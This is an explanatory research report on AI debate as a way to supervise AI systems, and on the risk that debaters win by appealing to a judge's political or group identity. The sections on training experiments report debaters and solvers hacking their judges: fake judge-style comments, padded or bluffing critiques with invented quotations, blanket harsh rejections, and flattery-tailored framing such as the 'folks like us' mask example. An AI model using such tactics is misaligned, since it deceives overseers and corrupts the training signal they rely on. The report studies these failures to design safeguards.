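# Protecting AI debate judges from arguments that appeal to their identity

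## AI debate, identity-laden framing and how to measure a safeguard

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot easily answer alone. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers. A judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer, and the debater who argued for it earns a reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), among others, are still developing it.

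AI debate depends heavily on the judge. People may weigh evidence less evenly when it touches a political, religious or cultural group they belong to. A debater can exploit this by presenting its own evidence as favorable to the judge's group, or its opponent's as hostile to it, whatever the evidence shows. Identity-laden framing is wording like this, which ties a claim to the values or standing of the judge's group without adding any evidence for it. Possible safeguards include rewriting the arguments in neutral language, using judges from opposed groups, confining debaters to the facts, and rewarding a debater for flagging its opponent's framing. Whether any of these works depends on why judges go wrong, which psychologists disagree about.

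### How a debate runs

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater takes an answer. In the 2018 version the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. Experimenters often assign opposite answers instead, so that one side has to defend a falsehood.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
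5. The winner gains what the loser loses (the game is "zero-sum"), and training pushes each debater towards whatever raises its chance of winning.

The purpose of debate is to train the debaters. Once they have learned to give answers that survive attack, users can ask them for an answer without a debate.

The case for trusting answers that survive a debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Their example with prime numbers shows how it could hold. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the primes below a billion and must then say how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. After about thirty halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and a judge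 who could never have counted all the primes can catch the lie by checking whether that number is prime.

The general version is a theorem. Let H be the judge's procedure for deciding, and suppose H can only do checks that a computer finishes quickly (in "polynomial time"). In a debate of two statements about a question q, the first debater wins if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, H still decides in its favour:

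∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

With more rounds and perfect play on both sides, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that level. They also ran a small experiment in which debaters chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

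*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews later experiments with text, which have had mixed results. Debate helped judges when skilled humans debated, but not when GPT-4, a 2023 model, replaced them. Debates about code before judges who could not program gave mostly negative results.

### How a judge's error turns into a reward

The debaters in the formula are trying to convince a particular judge, H, so the winning x depends on who H is. If H is a careful fact-checker, the winning x is a good argument, but if she also favors her own party, it is the argument that works best on her given that bias. The theorem doesn't protect against this, since it assumes that the judge gets the final, simplest step right.

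Training can teach a debater to exploit a judge's consistent biases. A judge's random mistakes, say in one debate out of ten, favour no particular style of argument, so they don't consistently push training toward one. But suppose that between two equally good arguments, the judge picks the one that flatters her party 60% of the time. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the flattering argument averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per debate, and the plain one averages −0.2. Training then makes flattering arguments more frequent, even if the debater has no concept of party loyalty and no intention to manipulate anyone.

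When debaters train against each other, both will probably end up using identity-laden framing, because whichever one stopped would start losing. The advantages each gains from it cancel fully only if the framing works equally well for true and false answers. If the judge's group already leans towards the false answer, the dishonest debater can frame its answer more easily.

Debate's existing defences also miss identity-laden framing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) restates the original proposal's rule that the judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, this rule makes lying a losing strategy. But every factual sentence in an identity-laden argument can be accurate, and a phrase like "people like us can see this" leaves the opponent with very little to refute.

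Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge could still produce unbiased debates if she corrects herself once somebody points out the bias, but if she happily accepts whatever reinforces it, the debates would be more biased than she is, and the best debater for her "might be quite malicious". They suggest that debate may therefore work only for judges above some level of ability, though they call this only an intuition and say nobody knows whether people are above that level. Their examples of misleading behaviour include an AI system that learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because they sound more convincing that way, which is close to the subject of this report. They also ask whether calm, factual statements would be easier to judge than emotional ones, and allow that the opposite might be true.

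Human judging is slow, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. If those verdicts are biased, a model that predicts them well will reproduce the bias in far more debates than people read.

More recent work treats the problem as open. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists systematic cognitive biases and "moral blind spots" among the ways human raters could introduce errors into a training signal. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name biased judgement and contested values as two of five bottlenecks in human supervision. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out in detail what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, but they assume "good human input", meaning that judges reward correct answers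 reliably enough over the questions they actually see. They limit the sketch to AI research tasks, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and leave out questions involving value judgements. That is a reasonable way to limit a first safety argument, but it doesn't help much with purely factual questions that are also politically charged.

### Identity-protective cognition

A debater who uses identity-laden framing would be exploiting what psychologists call identity-protective cognition, the proposed tendency to assess evidence in ways that keep one's beliefs in line with one's group. The reasoning is that, for example, one citizen's opinion about gun control has no noticeable effect on crime, so being wrong does her no harm, but disagreeing with her friends may harm her a good deal.

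Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea on 1,111 US adults. Each participant saw a small table of invented results and had to say what it showed. In one version, the table concerned a skin cream. Among the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse; among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of the users improved, against 84% of the non-users, but the cream seems to work at a glance because 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. For the rest of the sample, the table showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns.

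Overall, 59% of answers were wrong. On the skin cream version, people who scored higher on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers, and the habit of using it) did better, whatever their politics. On the gun ban version, highly numerate participants whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, stopping at the first-glance answer when it suited them and doing the division when it didn't.

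If that is right, hiring cleverer judges is unlikely to fix debate. But the effect arises only under narrow conditions. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become markers of group membership. Americans do not split by party, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections. A fact can acquire such a meaning by accident or through somebody's "strategic calculation", and a debater that learns identity-laden framing would be a new source of such calculation.

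### The dispute over replication and cause

The extra polarization among numerate people has not replicated well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with an analysis plan fixed in advance. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, the repeat had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues; 746 participants) found that people read data in their own side's favour, but highly numerate people did so no more than others. An earlier attempt, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, had the same result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists further null results and describes the science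 as "hardly settled".

The uncertainty is mostly about the role of numeracy. Several of these studies still find that people read a table more accurately when its result suits them, and this simpler effect matters most for debate.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), object to a standard experimental design in which identical methods lead to a politically welcome conclusion for some participants and an unwelcome one for others. People usually already believe the conclusions they welcome, so the design usually varies both political appeal and fit with prior beliefs. If participants judge the methods differently, the experimenter cannot tell whether they were protecting their group or comparing a new result with what they thought they knew.

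An invented example makes this concrete. Two readers see a study reporting that a gun ban raised crime. Both think there is an even chance that the study is sound. A sound study reports the truth, and an unsound one reports either result at random. The first reader starts out 90% sure that bans lower crime, and the second is 90% sure that they raise it. By Bayes' rule, the first reader should now put the probability that the study is sound at

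(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

The same calculation for the second reader, with 0.9 in place of 0.1, gives about 64%. The two readers disagree sharply about the same study even though neither has thought about any group.

This fits the gun-ban experiment a little less well, because participants had to say what the table showed, not whether they believed it. Still, people have more reason to check a first-glance answer when it surprises them. The original data contain a hint of this. Participants of average politics were 26 points more likely to get the answer right when the data showed crime rising. Kahan and colleagues themselves suggest that many people of all outlooks expected the ban not to work, which would make the gap an effect of prior belief rather than party.

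Yu and Opfer made a more direct comparison by giving the same kind of task to 1,000 US adults and measuring both their political identity and their prior attitude to gun control. The numeracy pattern appeared when they sorted people by prior attitude but not by political identity. This is suggestive, but accuracy on the first task was 49.9%, about chance, and they registered their plan after analysing the first 429 participants. People's prior attitudes may also have come from their group in the first place. In the study's most practical result, accuracy was 75% higher when the figures appeared as shaded number lines instead of a table, for both skin cream and gun bans, so some of what looks like partisanship is difficulty with fractions.

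The dispute matters for safeguards because removing identity cues helps only if the cues cause the error. Neutral wording could change the verdict of a judge who rejects an argument because it sounds like it comes from the other side. It won't change her verdict if she rejects the argument because she already holds a firm contrary belief. In that case she needs better evidence or a colleague with different beliefs.

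Even if Kahan and colleagues are right about everything, a safeguard that cleans up the debaters' wording cannot remove a cue that comes from the topic itself. Their gun-ban text already set out both sides' reasoning in neutral terms, and the participants still split, so the cue, if there was one, was the topic.

### A running example: cloth masks and surgical masks

Whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols (fine airborne droplets and particles) less well than surgical masks is a factual question, but it is closely related to a partisan dispute. Yu and Opfer list the effect of mask mandates on infections among the factual matters on which Americans take sides, and researchers have already staged debates on COVID-19 claims before judges with opposing beliefs. This example assumes that cloth masks do block aerosols less well and that the evidence below is accurate. Debater A defends the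 claim, and Debater B denies it, pointing out that a surgical mask often gapes at the cheeks while a homemade one can fit closely.

A plain version of A's argument runs like this:

A laboratory blew the same aerosol through homemade cloth masks and surgical masks and counted the particles that came out. More particles came through the cloth masks because household cotton lacks the layer of filtering fibres found in surgical masks.

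Here is the same argument for a judge whom A takes to be a conservative who resented the pandemic rules:

> Folks like us never needed a bureaucrat to tell us how to look after our families. A laboratory blew the same aerosol through homemade cloth masks and surgical masks and counted more particles coming through the cloth. Surgical masks contain a layer of fibres made for filtering, which household cotton lacks. The experts who had you cutting up old T-shirts were counting on you not to check. Homemade masks therefore block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

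The evidence is word for word the same, and the two new sentences have no bearing on how many particles pass through cotton. For a liberal judge, A could open with "those of us who trust science" and blame politicians who laughed at proper masks. B can do the same for the opposite answer, praising families who sewed masks for their neighbours while "the other side" sneered. Debaters can fit the frame to the judge almost regardless of whether the claim is true.

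### Three measures

The *framing effect* is the change in the share of judges choosing a side when that side uses the framing and the evidence stays the same. To measure it, an experimenter runs the debate twice with comparable groups of judges, once with A using the frame and once with B using it, and takes half the difference:

F = ½ × [P(judge picks A, when A frames) − P(judge picks A, when B frames)]

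F includes a factor of one half because the comparison combines two framing effects, one favouring A and one favouring B, and F is their average. The share that A would win without framing cancels out, so a debate in which A has a much stronger case can still give a usable figure.

Suppose 100 judges read the mask debate with A framing and 72 of them pick A. Another 100 read it with B framing, and 54 pick A. Then F = ½ × (0.72 − 0.54) = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. If 64 out of 100 would have picked A with no framing, then framing gained A 8 points and B 10, which averages to the same 9. If the two shares are 66% and 60% with a safeguard, F falls to 3 points, and the safeguard seems to have removed two thirds of the effect. But with only 100 judges per condition, the 6-point improvement has a margin of error of more than 9 points either way. A study would need about 500 judges in each of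 the four conditions for a good (80%) chance of detecting it.

Random assignment also resolves part of the dispute about causes. Both groups of judges have the same mix of prior beliefs, so a difference between them must come from the wording. That difference need not reflect group loyalty, however. People often rely on others who share their outlook to tell them who knows what, a habit that Kahan and colleagues consider normally reliable. A judge may therefore treat "folks like us" as a hint about whom to trust, and F includes that effect too. The experimenter should also calculate F separately for each identity group. If a frame moves conservatives 10 points towards A and liberals 10 points away, the average in an evenly mixed sample is zero, which hides two large effects.

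*Accuracy*, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, has to be measured separately from F. Since the mask claim is true, accuracy in the example is 72% when A frames and 54% when B frames, and the average, 63%, is almost the same as the 64% without framing. An experimenter who looked only at average accuracy would miss that framing lowers accuracy when the dishonest debater does more of it. An experimenter who looked only at F could make the opposite mistake, because a safeguard that garbled both arguments until the judges were guessing would reduce F to zero but also reduce accuracy to 50%.

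*Fidelity* is how much of the content relevant to the decision remains after the safeguard is applied. One way to measure it is to list the relevant points in the original argument and have readers check which they can still recover. A's plain argument has three: both kinds of mask faced the same aerosol, more particles came through the cloth, and surgical masks have a filtering layer that cotton lacks. If a rewritten version dropped the last point, fidelity would be two thirds, even if every judge still picked the right answer.

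The hard cases for fidelity are sentences that both appeal to a judge's identity and give her relevant information. Suppose B replies that a surgical-mask manufacturer paid for the laboratory test. To some judges that will sound like an attack on big business, and it may well sway them for that reason. But it is also a good reason to look more closely at the result, so a safeguard that deletes it to protect the judge removes information she needs.

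## How judges with opposing beliefs fare when no safeguard is in place

Whether a safeguard is worth the information it removes depends on how badly judges do without one. The closest evidence comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which people who disagreed about the pandemic judged AI debates about COVID-19. Skeptics and people with mainstream views both became more accurate, by about the same amount. This is encouraging for debate, but the debaters weren't trained to win and knew nothing about their judges. Experiments that change either condition have less reassuring results.

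### The COVID-19 debates

Rahman and colleagues chose 121 factual claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers, including the claim about cloth and surgical masks used here as the running example. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. The debaters had three rounds and could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the wrong answer. The judge could not open those pages, but she could question the debaters in every round. She gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

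A survey of 650 people in the United States supplied 68 judges. Half held mainstream views. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. After the researchers removed incomplete and hurried sessions, 448 debates and 448 consultancies remained. This is how often the judges were right before and after each kind of session:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
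|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges, who already accept the science, and 4.7 points among skeptics, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, so the leads differ because of consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics, if anything, more accurate.

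The skeptics' figure is also imprecise. With about 220 sessions of each kind judged by skeptics, the 4.7-point lead has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. The margin is wider after accounting for judges who appear more than once.

Rahman and colleagues also compared the two groups within debate. After they adjusted for experience with language models and for living in a city, suburb or rural area, the odds of a correct verdict were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for skeptics (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.71). If skeptics score 69%, this interval corresponds to a score of about 61% to 79% for mainstream judges. So there is no sign that skeptics did worse, but a fairly large disadvantage could have gone unnoticed.

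Debate helped mostly by keeping judges who started with the right answer from switching to the wrong one. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, about 60% of mainstream judges who had started with the right one switched. In debate, where one side always argues for the wrong answer, only about 13% did. Most of this gap seems to come from having an opponent there to object.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

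One of the published consultancy transcripts shows a judge reaching the wrong answer without any appeal to identity. The judge, a skeptic, began 75% confident in the true claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the coronavirus. The consultant argued the opposite in a dry style with many citations. After the third round the judge replied, "i think the spread of covid was over rated", and then answered "false" with 100% confidence, reasoning that the virus would otherwise have spread more. The consultant never mentioned the judge's outlook or group. The judge made the connection unaided, so editing the consultant's language could not have prevented it. If the judge had made that remark in the first round, the consultant could also have learned a good deal about the judge from it. A debater that starts out knowing nothing about its judge may therefore learn about them during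 the debate.

### What the COVID-19 debates leave open

Some of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy may come from better or more practised judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 7-point gain within the debates doesn't depend on that comparison, but it was still measured among unusually careful judges, and the 17 left out may have included the people a debater could most easily sway.

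A bigger problem here is that the two groups differ in belief, and sharing a belief is not the same as sharing an identity. Someone can doubt that vaccines work without thinking of vaccine doubters as "people like us". Many of the claims also had no obvious connection to either group's beliefs, such as whether men tend to have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, or whether flight had helped bats evolve protection against viruses. Even the mask claim does not clearly match one group's beliefs, since a person who strongly believes in masks might be reluctant to accept that cloth masks work less well.

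Mainstream judges and skeptics also had similar accuracy before the debates, at 64.2% and 62.0% respectively. One group should have started well behind if the claims had divided the judges as sharply as the gun-ban tables in the numeracy experiments were meant to. As a set, the claims seem to have been hard for both groups. They are therefore a good test of whether debate helps people with difficult questions, but a weaker test of whether it helps people whose group has already settled on the wrong answer.

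Rahman and colleagues had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the debaters' arguments for a list of persuasion strategies. By far the most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which both raters detected in 67% of debates. Building rapport, encouraging empathy, telling stories and appealing to psychological needs were all rare. This is mildly encouraging, because the debaters still relied on evidence even though their prompt said that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". But the same prompt asked for a "scholarly yet assertive tone", and the debaters had no information about the judge's group that they could have used for flattery. The raters' list also included building on beliefs or values shared with the listener, the strategy closest to identity-laden framing, but the published table of results has no figure for it.

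### Debaters who knew the judge's politics

Rahman and colleagues also tested debaters who knew about their judge. The judge was GPT-4o role-playing one of the human participants. Its prompt gave that person's age, gender, education, religion and politics, along with a list of beliefs about COVID-19. In half of this experiment, the debaters received the same profile and an instruction to "use it to your advantage".

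The judge was almost equally accurate whether or not the debaters knew its profile. It was right in 78.5% of debates when they did and 77.3% when they did not. Both figures were higher than the 70.1% for human judges and the 69.8% for GPT-4o with no persona.

Both debaters received the profile, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears that knowing the judge's politics does a debater little good. If each gained 10 points by appealing to the judge's outlook, the gains would cancel and accuracy would not change. The previous section's measure, F, avoids this problem by letting only one side use the framing at a time. The same could easily be done here by giving the profile to the debater arguing for the truth in half of the debates and to its opponent in the other half, then comparing the results.

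GPT-4o with a persona may also be a poor substitute for the person. In debates, its verdicts matched the human judges' 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without a persona, so the profile made it no more like the people it described. It was also about 8 points more accurate than they were, which suggests that it did not share all their errors. An appeal to conservatives might have no effect on GPT-4o playing a conservative but work well on an actual one, or the reverse.

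The instructions also differed in small ways. The debaters who knew the profile had somewhat stricter rules about citing evidence, which may have kept them closer to the facts. Rahman and colleagues suggest repeating this version with human judges, which would be a much better test.

### Whether models adapt to an audience

When a model can choose which side to argue, a description of the judge does influence its choice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145 of the original 300.

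Next, they told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, and described a judge likely to disagree with the model's prior view. One model had put duty ahead of revenge, for example, so its judge was a vindictive person who approved of vigilantes. Each model could then choose which side to defend. In both debate and consultancy, the models mostly abandoned their prior view for the side that suited the judge, although nobody had trained them to win or told them to flatter anyone.

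Adapting to the judge's description did not obviously help the debaters. They were more persuasive when they argued for their own prior view than when they argued against it. But Carro and colleagues had told the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective, and it did not play the person described. The experiment therefore cannot show whether adapting would help with a judge who fit the description.

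In a debate with assigned answers, a debater can't switch sides to please the judge. It could adapt only by changing how it argues, which Carro and colleagues did not measure. The original version of debate, in which both debaters choose their own answers, may be more vulnerable, because if both pick the answer the judge's group prefers, nobody defends the unpopular answer, even if it is true.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on real audiences. Each of the 900 participants debated a topic with another person or with GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's demographic details. The researchers then measured how far participants agreed with their opponent. Compared with human opponents, GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).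 When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 with these details 64.4% of the time.

That comparison combines two advantages, being GPT-4 and knowing the audience. Comparing GPT-4 with and without details about the audience isolates the second. Having the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). These figures come from the *Author Correction* (2026) by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, which fixed a calculation error that had made the difference appear significant in the original article (P = 0.04). By the same conversion as before, informed GPT-4 would be more persuasive than uninformed GPT-4 about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. So the details probably helped, perhaps a good deal, but the study was too small to be sure.

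Earlier experiments with one-way messages had conflicting results on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported four studies with 1,788 participants in all, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than unmatched ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader's personal attributes added nothing. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) warns against concluding that tailoring cannot work. They had tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and they thought their result might be a lower bound.

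A debate judge's situation differs somewhat from all of these. Salvi and colleagues' participants argued back themselves, while a judge has a second AI system to argue back for her, and the COVID-19 consultancies suggest that this protects her a good deal. Tailoring can also be legitimate. Telling a parent how a policy affects schools may simply give her information she needs, and a measured benefit from personal details includes the effect of such arguments.

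### What training adds

All the debaters so far were ordinary chatbots prompted to debate. But debate is meant for training models, and training can produce tactics that a prompted model would rarely try.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest tests of this, run at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve difficult maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training, so they could see when the judge was fooled.

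Without an opponent, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. One trick was to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. The solver did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver no longer developed the same tricks, and the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. This is evidence in debate's favour, and it fits an earlier result from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which training debaters to win made their judges more accurate on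 reading-comprehension questions.

But the success depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In earlier runs with no limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on nearly every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking, winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right, is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. When they weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed even with the limit in place, inventing quotations from the solution and adding bold type and capitals.

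Instructing the critic to be honest did not help. One version of the prompt told it that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions, but after training it behaved just like a critic that had been told to attack. The scholarly style of Rahman and colleagues' debaters is therefore not very reassuring, because it came from a prompt and training can override a prompt.

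A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, went worse. It used easier competition problems, a different family of models, and a judge much weaker than the debaters. The critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the rules gave the critic a second turn, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. Carro and colleagues likewise found that speaking second gave a debater a significant advantage. The harsh critiques also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly.

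The solver still kept getting more accurate, because a correct answer remained its best chance of a reward even though the judge would probably reject it. Debate can therefore improve a model's answers while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. That may be tolerable if users rely only on the trained model's answers, but it doesn't help someone who reads the debate and wants to know which side to believe.

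Nobody has established why the two experiments had different results. Kenton and colleagues describe problem difficulty as a key difference in set-up, since the model in the concurrent work could already solve most of its problems before training. But they say they lack a detailed explanation of why debate kept their own judge reliable. The experiments also used different models, judges and length limits, and the concurrent experiment's results came from a single run of each set-up.

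Both experiments used mathematics problems, so neither tested an appeal to identity. But Kenton and colleagues report a relevant side result: when they trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver's success with the judge carried over to new problems much better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on every question, while each piece of mathematics helps with only some. Favoring an argument out of group loyalty would be an error of this kind. A debater that has learned to open with "folks like us" can use the phrase in debates about masks, taxes or school meals without knowing anything about those subjects.

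### How large the threat could be

None of these experiments kept the evidence fixed while changing only its appeal to the judge's group, so none gives a value for F. The case for expecting a serious problem rests on two claims. The first is that training teaches debaters to exploit their judge's weaknesses, which researchers have shown with AI judges on maths problems. The second is that people have a weakness for arguments that favour their own group, which psychologists dispute. If training exploits a judge's liking for long critiques, it would probably also exploit a liking for the judge's own side, but that is an inference.

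Salvi and colleagues' corrected figures allow a crude guess at how much a debater gains from knowing the judge. If knowing the audience raises a persuader's chance of success from 50% to about 60%, a debater would gain about 10 percentage points against an opponent that does not tailor its arguments. The true gain could be anywhere from zero to nearly 20 points. It could be smaller in a debate, because the opponent can reply, and larger after training, because GPT-4 had not been trained on the study's participants.

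Rahman and colleagues' human judges were 63% accurate before the debate and 70% accurate after it. If only the debater arguing for the wrong answer had used framing worth 10 points, the judges would have finished at about 60%, slightly below where they started.

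## Rewriting arguments in neutral language before judging

If a 10-point framing effect can cancel everything a judge gains from a debate, the most direct response is to remove the framing before the judge reads the arguments. In neutral rewriting, an editor, normally another AI model, does this by rewording what the debaters wrote. Experiments on human readers suggest that rewriting could help when a single loaded label is swaying people, but that much of their disagreement would remain. Rewriting can also delete information the judge needs.

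### How the procedure would work

In AI debate, neutral rewriting could have five steps.

1. The rewriter splits each debater's argument into separate claims.
2. It marks wording that praises, blames or signals membership of a group.
3. It replaces the marked wording, or deletes it if it has no bearing on the question.
4. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other.
5. The judge receives only the rewrite.

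Debaters gain nothing from framing that the rewriter reliably removes, so training should stop favouring it. This avoids the penalties that would be needed to ban such wording in the debaters' original arguments.

Prompts for making Wikipedia articles neutral already contain some rules that step 3 can use. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the model must use only information already in the sentence, and must copy the sentence unchanged if no part of Wikipedia's policy applies. In *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, the model must make as few changes as possible.

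Other Wikipedia rules would be harmful in a debate. The *WETBench* prompt also includes a rule against stating seriously contested assertions as facts. A debater's opponent contests nearly everything, so a rewriter that followed this rule would add "allegedly" to almost every sentence. Another rule requires the text to indicate the relative prominence of opposing views, which would show the judge which debater most people agree with.

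Step 4 is harder than it sounds, because a good neutral edit often changes what a sentence implies. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez et al., 2019) gives the example of a headline in which a politician is "exposed as" unprincipled, which the paper's software changes to "described as". Only the first version implies that he really is unprincipled, so a strict check would reject the edit. The check should therefore require the original to imply everything in the rewrite, so that the rewriter adds nothing, but require the rewrite to imply only those claims in the original that somebody has judged relevant to the question.

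Verbs like "exposed" and "proves" are harder to neutralize, because whether they are fair or loaded depends on whether the claim is true. Pryzant and colleagues suggest adding fact-checking to neutralizing software for this reason, but a rewriter that could reliably check the facts in a debate could already determine who should win.

### Rewriting the mask debate

Debater A's appeal to the conservative judge is easy to rewrite in neutral language. The rewriter deletes the two sentences about bureaucrats and experts. The remaining text is close to A's plain argument and keeps all three relevant points.

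Debater B's reply is harder:

> Of course the cloth did badly. Those experts taped both masks flat over a pipe so no air could leak round the edges, because they have never had to fit a mask on a wriggling child the way our families have. On a real face, a surgical mask often gapes at the cheeks, while a homemade one can fit closely.

Suppose the rewriter treats the whole second sentence as an attack on experts and produces this:

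> Cloth masks let more particles through in the laboratory test. When worn, a surgical mask often leaves gaps at the cheeks, while a homemade one can fit closely.

This rewrite reads well and sounds neutral, but it leaves out the most important qualification in B's argument. The laboratory taped the masks down, so its test measured the material and not the fit. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the test already allowed for gaps at the cheeks. The rewrite keeps two of B's three relevant points (the cloth did worse, and surgical masks gape on real faces) but omits that the tape stopped any leaks, so its fidelity is two thirds.

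The original implies everything in this rewrite, so a check that looks only for additions would pass it. A check for omissions would catch the mistake, because the rewrite neither mentions nor implies the tape. A better rewrite would be "The laboratory taped both masks flat over a pipe, so no air could leak round the edges."

### What identity cues and labels do to human readers

Kahan, who led the numeracy experiment on gun bans, had earlier tested how readers respond when they can tell which side an advocate is on. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), Kahan, Braman and colleagues asked 1,538 US adults about vaccinating all girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. One group saw no arguments. A second read one short argument for vaccination and one against. The third and largest group read the same two texts,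 each beneath a photograph of a fictional expert and a list of his books. *The War on American Manhood*, for example, suggested a traditionalist, and *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia* suggested an egalitarian.

The researchers compared "hierarchical individualists", who favour traditional roles and self-reliance, with "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective responsibility. The table gives each group's estimated ratings on a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher number means seeing more risk and less benefit.

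| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without advocates | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Arguments from the expected advocates | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Arguments from advocates equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Arguments from the reverse of the expected advocates | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

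With the "expected" advocates, a hierarchical individualist opposed the vaccine and an egalitarian communitarian defended it. Having the advocates swap sides moved hierarchical individualists from 3.27 to 2.93, while the arguments stayed the same. Half of that difference, 0.17 points, is the nearest equivalent here to the framing effect F, and it is about the same for egalitarian communitarians.

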